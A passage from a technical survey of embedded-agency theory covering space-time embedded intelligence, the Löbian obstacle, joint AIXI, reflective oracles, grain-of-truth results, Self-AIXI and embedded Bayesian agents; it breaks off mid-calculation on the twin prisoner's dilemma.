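The final definition compares initial programs, and programmers can choose which one to install. It therefore doesn't need a theory of what the agent could have done otherwise, which Soares found hard to define for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. Orseau and Ring conclude that only those who write the first program exercise genuine choice.

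This only shifts the problem to the programmers, who are also part of the world. If the world is deterministic, it determines which program they will install. Orseau and Ring accept that the agent is ultimately a product of the world's initial conditions. They suggest asking which worlds would most probably have produced a given agent, a question that makes no sense in a theory where the agent exists from the first step.

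The framework also leaves open where the agent ends. The square of cells that contains the initial program has a clear edge, but its contents soon mix with their surroundings, and the heart of the agent may drift away from where it began. After the first step, π_t is better understood as whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates. That part can be the whole grid, so utility could be the number of live cells.

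The programmers can therefore score the outcome without identifying the agent. But they can't use the definition to decide whether a copy on another computer is the same agent, or when an agent has died. Martin and colleagues treat death as missing probability, but under this definition a destroyed memory has contents like any other, and the utility function determines how bad those contents are.

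Orseau and Ring avoid self-reference in a similar way. Their definition ranks programs by their results, so it doesn't require a theory of the agent's own reasoning. The agent seems to need one because its calculations about its actions also affect the world, but the best program will reason about itself exactly as much as that helps.

Self-reference returns when a program has to design its own replacement. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent that has a safe default action and departs from it only if it can prove that another action is at least as good. One such action is to install a successor that works in the same way:

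1. The successor will depart from its own default only when it has a proof that this is at least as good.
2. The agent can approve the successor if it can assume that whatever the successor proves is true.
3. If both use the same axioms, the agent must therefore assume that its own axioms prove only true statements.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that proves this about itself can prove anything at all, including falsehoods.

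An agent with consistent axioms therefore can't use this reasoning to approve even an obviously safe rewrite. This is the Löbian obstacle.

If the designers add the missing assumption, the agent can put off a task forever. Suppose it wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or have proof that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

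One partial solution is to give each successor weaker axioms than its predecessor, but an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. A better one uses an endless sequence of axiom systems, where an agent using one system can trust the next about a limited class of statements, such as "up to step t, the agent has not destroyed the world" for every t. Fallenstein and Soares consider the problem still open. It doesn't make Orseau and Ring's definition inconsistent, since a program that never approves a rewrite, or never presses its button, gets a low value. But the definition doesn't help programmers find a self-improving agent that avoids both failures.

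### Where the probabilities come from

The definition also leaves its users to supply ρ themselves, as Soares objects. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal prior biased with all the relevant knowledge people have, and admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

Unlike AIXI, the initial programs in Π^l̃ are ordinary programs, so a computable world can contain any of them. A universal prior ρ has the advantage of giving such a world positive weight, so it satisfies the grain of truth condition for the people who compare the programs, though they can't compute ρ exactly.

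Without the added knowledge, however, a universal prior would be nearly useless for comparing programs. Given only the initial contents of a memory, one of the simplest predictions is that they will never change. Every program that starts with an intact heart, however badly written, would then get much of its value from worlds in which nothing happens. To tell good programs from bad ones, ρ has to include the fact that the memory belongs to a working computer in a world with physics like ours.

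More broadly, Wyeth and Hutter think the definition captures all the problems of embeddedness but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. The agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world.

Orseau had answered a similar complaint in a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He agrees that the framework is general enough to describe a stone, as an agent that ignores its inputs and always gives the same output. But he thinks reality is like that too, since an artificial agent that copied itself across many computers and robots would be hard to identify as a single thing. To those who find the framework too difficult to use, he replies, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world." He also limits its scope, saying that the traditional framework is safe as long as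 nothing can affect the agent's brain.

This is a good defence of the definition as a description of the problem, but Wyeth and Hutter were asking for a theory that helps solve it. Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks), their framework may be a step back from Russell's, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations. Proving theorems also seems to require more structure than the definition provides. For example, Lewandowski and colleagues' bounds on how far an agent can keep adapting rely on marked input and output cells and on using the environment itself as the universal machine.

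### Adding the observer's location

Hutter's observer localisation could be used to construct the missing ρ. A universe program q would supply the physics, and an observer program s would find the agent's memory in the resulting history and extract its contents. In 2014 Leuenberger combined observer localisation with space-time-embedded intelligence, but to answer questions about personal identity and ethics rather than to construct ρ.

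Leuenberger first replaces the agent's policy and the observer's experience with a single "mind-state", because both encode the state of a brain. A random program on a universal machine prints a sequence of mind-states, which gives every sequence its universal prior. You know your present mind-state a but not its position in the sequence, so he gives position n a higher probability when a shorter program can print n. He then shows that the probability of finding yourself in state a is, up to a constant factor, the weight that UDASSA gives to an observer-moment.

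For a human mind-state, the shortest program that prints it is a complete theory of everything in Hutter's sense, and Leuenberger uses this to revise the simulation argument. That argument counts all minds equally and concludes that if future civilisations run enough simulations of people like us, we are almost certainly in one. Leuenberger multiplies the number of simulated minds by the average weight of the programs that extract them from the world's history, and does the same for biological minds. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated minds for every biological one, but each takes 10 more bits to extract from the state of a computer than a biological mind takes to extract from a brain. The two effects nearly cancel, so you are about equally likely to be either. With 20 extra bits, the chance that you are simulated is about one in a thousand.

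He next asks how much you should value the utility of another mind-state b. The answer is roughly

$$w(b\mid a)\approx 2^{-K(b\mid a)}$$

where K(b | a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b from a. If your own state tomorrow takes 1,000 bits to produce from your present state, and a stranger's takes 1,020, the stranger's gets about a millionth of the weight. Leuenberger proposes to settle several debates by comparing such weights. A teleporter is safe if your state after the journey gets about as much weight as it would have if you had stayed at home. Caring about everyone equally is more rational than egoism if other people's states get about as much weight as your own future states.

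The combination gives Orseau and Ring's theory a definite prior and a way to handle an agent that doesn't know where or when it is. It doesn't give them the distribution they most needed, one for choosing between initial programs. Their ρ describes what will happen to the memory if the programmers install π₁, whereas Leuenberger's weights describe how similar two mind-states are as pieces of information. His sequences need not be in time order, so a state from the agent's past can count as much as one from its future, and a similar brain that the agent could never affect can count as much as one that it could. He replies that an agent can ignore anything it cannot influence, but the theory doesn't define influence. He considers how an agent could influence a string that a program has already determined, but leaves the reader to handle this like any other puzzle about free will.

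Leuenberger also narrows the goals an agent can have. Orseau and Ring let utility be any function of the memory's whole history, while he defines it as the pleasure minus the suffering in a single mind-state.

The applications have produced no numbers so far. Leuenberger calls finding usable approximations a "grand challenge", and the formulas hold only up to constant factors that depend on the universal machine. Changing the machine could easily make a difference of ten bits, which is enough to reverse his conclusion about simulations. He suggests that researchers agree on one model of computation, perhaps one that generates networks, but agreement would not make the choice correct.

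This matters most for his claim about artificial minds. He argues that if engineers built hardware from which minds were extremely hard to extract, the minds running on it would have almost no weight, and people could exploit them without having to treat them as equals. It is hard to see why a mind should matter less because its hardware takes longer to describe. A closer combination of the two theories would leave out such weights. It would still choose the initial program, but would use q and s only to predict what happens to the memory after the programmers switch the machine on.

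## Agents that predict their own actions by the same rules as the world

Orseau and Ring's final definition doesn't distinguish actions or observations from other events, which gives theorists little to use in proofs. A much smaller change to AIXI keeps both. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and output percepts, so they don't predict the actions. We can instead write actions and percepts as one string, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and have each hypothesis predict the whole string, so that it has to explain the agent's actions like any other event.

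Theorists usually assumed that such an agent would fail, and some designed more elaborate agents for that reason. Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of the simple version, which they call joint AIXI, so they provided one in 2025.

### Joint AIXI

Let w_i be the prior weight of hypothesis i, and let ν_i(x) be the probability it gives to a string that begins with x. Suppose the agent has history h and considers the action a. The weight of hypothesis i is then

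$$w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}$$

Joint AIXI predicts the next percept by averaging the hypotheses' predictions with these weights, and it plans ahead as AIXI does. When Joint AIXI considers an action, hypotheses that made that action likely gain weight, whereas AIXI's weights stay the same because it treats actions as inputs.

Suppose a robot faces two doors and considers it equally likely that its world is generous or mean. In a generous world it gets a reward of 1 whichever door it opens, and in a mean world it gets nothing. Robots like this one open the left door 90% of the time in a generous world and 10% of the time in a mean one. AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from either door. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 from the left door and 0.1 from the right, because it treats opening the left door as evidence that the world is generous. It would still open the left door if doing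 so carried a penalty of 0.2, even though the choice of door doesn't affect whether the robot gets the reward of 1.

This is a form of evidential decision theory. Wyeth and Hutter also define a mixture that avoids it. They first turn each hypothesis into an environment, which discards its predictions about actions, and then combine the environments. In the example, the weights stay equal whichever door the robot considers.

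Unlike AIXI, Joint AIXI can describe a damaged computer that chooses badly, but it loses much of this advantage when it plans. Suppose an anvil has fallen and the camera has gone black. Under one hypothesis, the anvil crushed the computer and the arm will never move again. Under another, it only cut the camera's cable. Lifting the arm has zero probability under the first hypothesis, so the agent leaves that hypothesis out when it evaluates the action, and values lifting the arm as if its computer had survived. An agent deciding whether to drop the anvil would therefore overrate what it could do afterwards.

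### An environment that repeats the last action

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. After the actions 1, 0, 0, 1, the history is 11000011. The best policy is to choose 1 every time.

AIXI's predictor learns this environment whatever the agent does. A short program that copies its input fits every history, and if that program is n bits long, AIXI gives the actual reward a probability of one half or less at most n times. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee, because its hypotheses must also predict the actions, and a hypothesis that copies correctly can lose most of its weight by predicting the actions badly.

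Since it is hard to prove anything about which actions joint AIXI takes, Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose them. They can then use a result about strings in which every even bit repeats the bit before it. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that the universal prior M can fail to learn this pattern, although any child would see it. Their proof rests on a string z after which M expects nothing more:

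1. Pick a number n and start with the empty string.
2. Run the approximation of M from below. Whenever the total for the string followed by some bit exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, append the other bit.
3. Each such step abandons more than 2⁻ⁿ of a total weight of at most 1, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The string then stops growing, and we call it z.
4. Neither continuation of z has a weight above 2⁻ⁿ. But z itself has a much larger weight, because this recipe is a short program that needs only the number n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits.

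For n = 30, the two continuations together have a weight of at most 2⁻²⁹, while z has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰, leaving aside a constant factor. Under M, the odds that the string ends after z are therefore about half a million to one. Most of M's weight is on programs that print nothing more after z, such as the recipe itself, which prints z and then waits forever for a total to rise.

The adversary joins many such strings, with n growing, and uses the result as the agent's actions. For every program that prints those actions and then stops printing, a slightly longer one prints each action twice and stops just before the last copy. M therefore keeps assigning probability to the history ending between an action and its reward. The probability of the correct reward does not converge to 1, although it always stays above some positive constant. If we interpret missing probability as a chance of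 death, the agent keeps expecting to die before receiving the reward that copies its action.

Normalisation fixes this by dividing the weight of each continuation by the total for both, so that the two probabilities add up to one. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised prior eventually predicts every bit that a computable rule fixes, even if the other bits follow no rule. In the proof, anyone who knows the rule can run each program that outputs a wrong reward and cut it off there, so that it acts like a program that prints one finite string and halts. As the history grows, the weight of programs that print exactly that history and halt becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs whose output begins with it. The normalised probability of a wrong reward therefore approaches zero.

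Wyeth and Hutter conclude that joint AIXI with a normalised prior learns to predict any deterministic environment that never stops sending percepts, whatever actions an adversary picks.

### How fast it learns, and what nobody has proved

The proof by Lattimore and colleagues depends on an unpublished theorem, cited as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public proof of it. They gave a new proof of convergence for rules that a program can always check, and obtained the first convergence rates. They also think the failure without normalisation occurs for only some versions of the universal prior.

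Let the error at a step be the probability that the predictor gives to the wrong bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that if the errors on the rule's bits are raised to any power above 1, such as squared, their sum is finite. The sum of the errors themselves can be infinite, even when the rule is just to repeat the previous bit. This is because M is approximated from below, so the approximation can only add probability, never remove it. It must therefore assign some probability before it is clear where that probability will be needed.

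If the predictor's errors were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they would tend to zero but their sum would be unbounded. The predictor would be 99.9% sure of the reward by about the thousandth step. But it would give the rule only about a 1/N chance of holding up to step N, so it would also be almost sure that the rule would eventually fail. Bauwens and Kuznetsov call sequences that cause such errors "fearful". All of them are incomputable, and a random source with computable probabilities produces one with probability zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also note that the sum of the errors is always bounded if the predictor takes the unpredictable bits as inputs, as AIXI does with actions. Joint AIXI's hypotheses therefore make it a worse predictor than AIXI in this environment, even after normalisation.

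The normalisation result covers only deterministic environments. Nobody knows whether the normalised predictor would learn the 90% probability if the reward matched the action only 90% of the time. Wyeth and Hutter think a general result of this kind is unlikely.

We also don't know what happens when joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and it may never produce the adversary's sequence. In the copying environment, an agent that settled on action 1 would produce an endless run of 1s, which is easy to learn. Joint AIXI could therefore fail only if it kept returning to 0 in some incomputable pattern. That seems unlikely, but we can't rule it out just because a real agent's actions would be computable, since joint AIXI's need not be.

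### Harder to compute than its own hypotheses

The adversary uses M's own predictions to defeat it. Joint AIXI also uses M's predictions, but to raise its reward, so half of its history, the actions, comes from a process that may be harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Leike and Hutter showed that the original AIXI is not even limit computable. Joint AIXI therefore lacks a grain of truth, meaning a hypothesis that matches the true process, and the usual convergence theorems do not apply without one.

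Making the hypotheses more powerful does not help by itself. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers hypotheses that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program halts. With an ordinary oracle, the best predictor over these hypotheses is harder to compute than the hypotheses are. If the hypotheses get an oracle strong enough to compute that predictor, the new best predictor is harder still. If it were no harder to compute than the hypotheses, one of them could look up its forecast and always print the bit with the lower forecast probability. The predictor would then never learn that hypothesis, even though it is in the predictor's own class.

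Game theorists met the same difficulty when they asked how players learn to predict each other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game and act optimally on their beliefs about each other's strategies. If those beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that the players consider each other's actual strategies possible, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

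*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is also in the class. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may fall outside the class. Before 2016, theorists knew only toy classes that contain their own best replies, and several impossibility results.

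### Reflective oracles

Matching pennies shows the problem in a single round. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that has the other's source code and tries to run it, neither ever finishes. Even if both could predict each other, no pair of fixed choices would be consistent, because one player would always do better by switching.

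*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) resolves this with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. The oracle takes questions about machines that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Given input x, does machine T print 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no.

To define it exactly, let λ(1|x) and λ(0|x) be the probabilities that T, run with the oracle O, prints 1 or 0. Their sum is less than one if T might run forever. The oracle is reflective if, for every T and x, there is a number q such that

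$$\lambda(1\mid x)\;\le\; q\;\le\;1-\lambda(0\mid x),\qquad O(T,x,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p<q\\ 0 & \text{if } p>q\end{cases}$$

Here O(T, x, p) is the oracle's probability of answering 1. If p equals q, this probability can be anything from 0 to 1. If T always prints a bit, q is the probability that it prints 1. If T prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, q can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle divides the probability of running forever between the outputs 0 and 1, so every machine gets an ordinary probability distribution.

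A program can contain its own code, so a machine can query whether it will print 1 with probability greater than one half. Suppose it then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| Oracle's chance of answering 1 | Machine's chance of printing 1 | Answer the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | always 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | always 1 |
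| 0 | 1 | always 1 |

The fixed answers in the first and last rows contradict themselves, and so does any uneven mixture of the two. Only the middle row is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this question by a fair coin toss.

This works for one machine, but the oracle must answer every question about every machine consistently. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. They treat a complete set of guesses, one for each question and one for each machine's output, as a point in an infinite-dimensional space. A correction rule replaces each guess with the values that are consistent with the other guesses. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that the rule leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is a reflective oracle.

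An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, scaled to utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent describes a machine that prints 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, here 0.375, and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds one half. The oracle returns 0, meaning no, so the agent takes action 0. The utilities may depend on other agents that consult the same oracle. These agents need no special treatment because they are part of the world program. In matching pennies, the only consistent answers make both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium.

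### Reflective AIXI and games between equals

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) applies a reflective oracle to AIXI. The hypotheses of the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, are machines that can query the oracle, and the agent needs only the same oracle to choose its actions. Its hypotheses can therefore include worlds that contain reflective AIXI itself or other agents just as powerful.

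The first existence proof gave no way to find a reflective oracle. In 2016 Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all possible questions and builds a table of answers. At stage k, the table covers the first k questions and gives each probability to k binary digits. The algorithm runs the machines those questions are about for k steps and checks the table against what they print. If it finds no contradiction, it adds one question to the table and one more digit to each probability. If every extension fails, it goes back and tries another table. Each stage has finitely many possible tables, so the algorithm returns to it only finitely often, and each answer eventually settles.

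Leike and colleagues prove that such an oracle cannot reveal whether a program halts. If a machine never halts, the oracle can fill in the missing probability in many ways, and its random answers remove the information needed to tell whether the machine halts.

The random answers also resolve exact ties between actions, one of the obstacles that kept AIXI from being limit computable. At a tie, a reflective oracle can give either answer, and both actions are optimal. Reflective AIXI's policy is therefore limit computable.

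Leike and colleagues use this to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class of policies contains every computable policy and a best policy for any suitable prior over the class. Agents that learn about each other in this way can therefore all have a grain of truth, meaning that each gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow.

Even with a grain of truth, agents that don't know the game can still play badly. In one example, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but each began with a strong belief that any departure from its own pattern would bring zero reward forever. Neither tests this belief, so each keeps playing optimally given its beliefs, and they never reach an equilibrium.

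Thompson sampling avoids the trap by making the agent explore enough to learn the game. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. If all the agents do this, then for any ε > 0, the probability that a given agent could gain more than ε by switching policy tends to zero. The agents may still play badly in situations that never arise, since they learn nothing about them.

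In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) extend the theory from two symbols to any finite number and give more complete proofs. Two of them, Leike and Taylor, also wrote the 2016 paper and now say it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. In that problem, players repeat a known game forever and act optimally on their beliefs, without Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues prove that these players also converge to an approximate equilibrium. For unknown games, they prove that one set of limit-computable strategies converges in every computable game, with any number of players.

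All the players must consult the same oracle, and this assumption can coordinate their choices. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. By the 2015 theorems, some reflective oracle makes both keep left and another makes both keep right. The drivers never have to agree on a side because the oracle they share determines it.

### Learning a rule that covers only part of the history

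With reflective oracles, we can return to the environment that repeats the agent's actions. Kusum considers a predictor ξ that mixes all machines with access to one reflective oracle, weighted by program length. Like M, this predictor belongs to the class it mixes. Unlike with M, one of the machines in the mixture can compute the predictor's forecasts to any precision. It finds a forecast q by binary search, using the oracle to compare q with one half, then with a quarter or three quarters, and so on.

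Suppose we know a rule for the rewards but nothing about the actions. We can build a hypothesis ν that predicts rewards by the rule and uses ξ's forecasts for actions. Since ξ's forecasts are computable with the oracle, ν is also in the class and has positive weight. The same construction fails for M because M's forecasts are only limit computable, so a hypothesis can't generally copy them.

For every string x, whoever or whatever chose its bits, Kusum proves that

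$$\sum_{t\le n}\ln\frac{\nu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\;\le\;\big(K_\xi(\nu)+C\big)\ln 2$$

Here K_ξ(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν from ξ's forecasts, and C is a constant independent of ν. The left side is ξ's cumulative log-loss minus ν's, where a predictor's log-loss is −ln p for an event to which it gave probability p. At every action, ν and ξ give the same forecast, so the logarithm is zero. At every reward in the copying environment, ν gives the correct bit probability 1, so the term equals ξ's log-loss on that bit.

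The bound therefore limits the predictor's total loss on the rewards over all time. If K_ξ(ν) + C is 100 bits, the predictor can give the correct reward a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, whatever actions the adversary picks. The bound restores the kind of guarantee AIXI has for this environment. It also bounds the sum of the errors, which can be infinite for the normalised M.

| Predictor | Learns to expect the echo? | Sum of its errors | Learns a 90% echo? |
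|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI's, with actions as inputs | yes | bounded | yes |
| Joint, not normalised | not always | can be infinite | not always |
| Joint, normalised | yes | can be infinite | unknown |
| Joint, with a reflective oracle | yes | bounded | yes |

The last column follows from a more general theorem about rules that only limit a probability to some range. Let d_t be the distance between the forecast at step t and the range that the rule allows. If the true source obeys the rule, then

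$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^{\,2}\Big]\;\le\;\big(K+C\big)\ln 2$$

where K is the length of a program for the limits of the range. For an environment that returns the action 90% of the time, the range is a single value, 0.9 or 0.1. With K + C again at 100, the expected number of rewards for which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the normalised M can learn random rules of this kind. Kusum answers the question for the reflective predictor and leaves it open for M.

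The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence. If it gives probabilities near 70% infinitely often, close to 70% of those events happen in the long run. All of these results cover only prediction and don't show that the agent chooses well. For example, a robot that never opens the right-hand door can make perfect forecasts about the left-hand one and still be wrong about which is better.

### Free computation and labelled actions

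Limit computability is far from practical. At stage 10, the search for an oracle covers ten questions, each answered to ten binary digits, which allows about 10³⁰ possible tables of answers. The program could also keep a table for a very long time and then discard it without warning. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness, but they call its unlimited computing power a serious limitation. An agent that already computes everything it needs has no obvious use for a faster chip, so it is unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

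In the Heating Up game, each step of reasoning warms the machine, but reflective AIXI reasons by querying an oracle, and its queries have no physical effect. So although it can consider a world that contains an agent like itself, it cannot consider one in which its own thinking has already destroyed the prize. Fallenstein and colleagues present their agents as an idealisation. They hope to find out, by studying embedded agents with unlimited computing power, which difficulties come from limited computing and which come from being part of the world.

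They also assume much of what an embedded agent would have to find out. They suggest imagining the agent inside a cellular automaton whose laws refer to the oracle, although nothing in known physics does. They then assume a program that takes an action and computes what would happen if the agent's decision-making part had produced it. Writing that program requires knowing which part of the world makes the agent's decisions. Joint AIXI and Kusum's predictor start from strings, so someone must first sort events into actions and percepts before applying them to an agent.

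## Agents that infer what others will do from what they do themselves

A robot that shares a corridor with others of its own model can learn about them by watching them. It can also notice what it does when someone blocks its path, and expect them to do the same. AIXI can learn about others only by watching them, because it never predicts its own actions. To use its own behaviour as evidence about others, an agent must predict that behaviour and believe that it has something in common with theirs. Self-AIXI, an earlier variant of AIXI, predicts its own behaviour but lacks that belief.

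### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, described an agent with two separate mixtures. One, written ξ, covers environments, as in AIXI. The other, written ζ, covers policies, and the agent updates it on its own past actions as if it were studying a stranger. After a history h, Self-AIXI chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where Q is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. Where AIXI's formula has a "max" for each later step, Self-AIXI relies on a forecast of its own behaviour.

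Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead, but its forecast of its own later actions improves as it learns. Suppose a robot in a maze starts out expecting to wander at random. Its first choices are only slightly better than wandering. Those choices enter its history, so ζ learns to expect them, and the next choices improve on that better behaviour. Learning thus gradually substitutes for planning further ahead. In experiments by Catt and colleagues, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

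Their main theorem states that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's, both judged by ξ, tends to zero. It needs three assumptions:

- The true environment is among those that ξ covers.
- Self-AIXI's own policy is among those that ζ covers. This is the grain of truth condition, applied to the agent itself.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy". Let the shortfall be the value an agent loses by not behaving optimally from some point on. The expected shortfall after the worst single action must stay below 1/γ times the expected shortfall after the agent's usual action, where γ is the factor by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, an unusual action may increase the shortfall by at most about 11%.

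Catt and colleagues did not determine which policy classes contain Self-AIXI, and Wyeth and colleagues later used reflective oracles to construct such a class. Catt and colleagues also conjectured that the off-policy condition holds except in exotic cases. That now looks doubtful, because a closely related condition fails for mixtures based on the universal prior, which a universal agent would use.

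The difficulty comes from actions the agent never takes, because its experience doesn't test its forecasts about them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, drop the off-policy condition and make the agent act at random with a small probability. If it has two actions and chooses at random 10% of the time, each action always has a probability of at least 5%, and any series of three actions has a probability of at least 1 in 8,000. The forecasts for all such series must then become accurate, because a large error in any of them would make the overall forecast inaccurate. Kim and Lee prove that this version of Self-AIXI eventually comes within a small margin of optimal behaviour. The margin depends on how often the agent acts at random.

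They prove the same for an agent called AIQI, which has no model of its environment. It predicts its future reward for each action and usually picks the action with the highest predicted reward. That reward depends on its future behaviour, so it also needs a grain of truth about itself.

Random actions are risky for an agent that can be destroyed. If an anvil is always within reach, such an agent will eventually drop it on itself. The theorem still holds, because no policy could do better once the computer is broken. Catt and colleagues note that agents with some stronger guarantees are certain to die.

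### Universes that include the agent

Self-AIXI's actions give it evidence only about its own policy. If a robot running Self-AIXI discovers that it always brakes at junctions, it learns nothing about whether other robots of the same model do.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues remove this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They define a universe as a probability distribution over one agent's entire history of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent and its environment together. Such a history contains much less than the output of one of Hutter's universe programs, which is the history of everything. It is closer to the output of a pair (q, s), with the agent's actions added to its observations.

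An embedded Bayesian agent updates a single mixture of universes, ρ, on both its actions and its percepts. Joint AIXI does the same, but Meulemans and colleagues require ρ to contain a grain of truth. The agent's predictions of its percepts and its own actions then converge to the true probabilities. The true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe the agent has to predict.

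These agents can choose actions in two ways. An agent using an embedded best response plans all its later actions, as AIXI does, and ignores its forecast of its own behaviour. A k-step planner plans k steps and relies on that forecast for the steps after them. When k is 1, it resembles Self-AIXI.

This choice matters for the anvil problem. When joint AIXI plans what to do after the anvil has fallen, it leaves out the hypothesis that its arm will never move again. A one-step planner doesn't choose its later actions in advance, so it can keep that hypothesis. If it predicts that the anvil will crush its computer and its arm will stop moving, it counts the lost rewards against dropping the anvil. It would still have to learn to predict this without dropping an anvil on its computer.

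### Similarity as shared information

Every universe λ that gives all histories a positive probability can be split into a policy π and an environment ν, which may contain other agents. Meulemans and colleagues define the degree of functional similarity in λ as

$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Here w(λ) is the prior weight of the universe λ, w(π) is the total weight of all universes with policy π, and w(ν) is the total weight of all universes with environment ν. The average of S over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other.

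Suppose two agents will each cooperate or defect once, and one of them has these beliefs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each row and column adds up to 0.5, so independent beliefs would put 0.25 in every cell. S is log₂(0.4/0.25), or 0.68 bits, where the choices match, and −1.32 bits where they differ. The average is 0.28 bits. Swapping the two columns describes an agent whose counterpart tends to do the opposite, but the average is still 0.28 bits, so the quantity doesn't measure resemblance, despite its name. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this, but they are interested in links that come from real similarity, which may arise because agents have a common origin, as organisms with shared genes do, or because they have found the same solution to the same problem.

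Taking such links into account can speed up learning. The limit on the agent's total prediction error is −log₂ w(λ) for the joint mixture, and −log₂ w(π) − log₂ w(ν) for two separate mixtures with the same marginal weights. The limits differ by S. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the joint mixture predicts at least as well as the separate mixtures on average over the prior, though a lower limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error in every universe.

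A prior that favours short programs creates such links by itself. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long. Describing a world with two copies of the agent takes those 1,000 bits once, plus perhaps 10 bits for the instruction to run the program twice. Describing a world with two unrelated agents of that length takes 2,000 bits, so the prior gives that world 2⁹⁹⁰ times less weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under the universal prior, the mutual information between policy and environment is always positive.

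However, an agent need not expect its neighbour to be a copy, because there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ unrelated programs of that length and their weights add up. Together, the worlds with an unrelated neighbour could have about 2¹⁰, or a thousand, times the weight of the world with a copy. The initial probability of a copy therefore depends on the 10 bits for "run it twice" and hardly at all on the length of the agent's program. The other 990 bits matter once the agent sees its neighbour act, because each matching choice rules out many unrelated programs but not the copy.

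### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. In the twin version, each player faces an exact copy of itself.

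An embedded Bayesian agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Let p be the probability that the other makes the same choice, whichever that is. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 3p,\qquad \text{defect: } p+5(1-p)=5-4p$$

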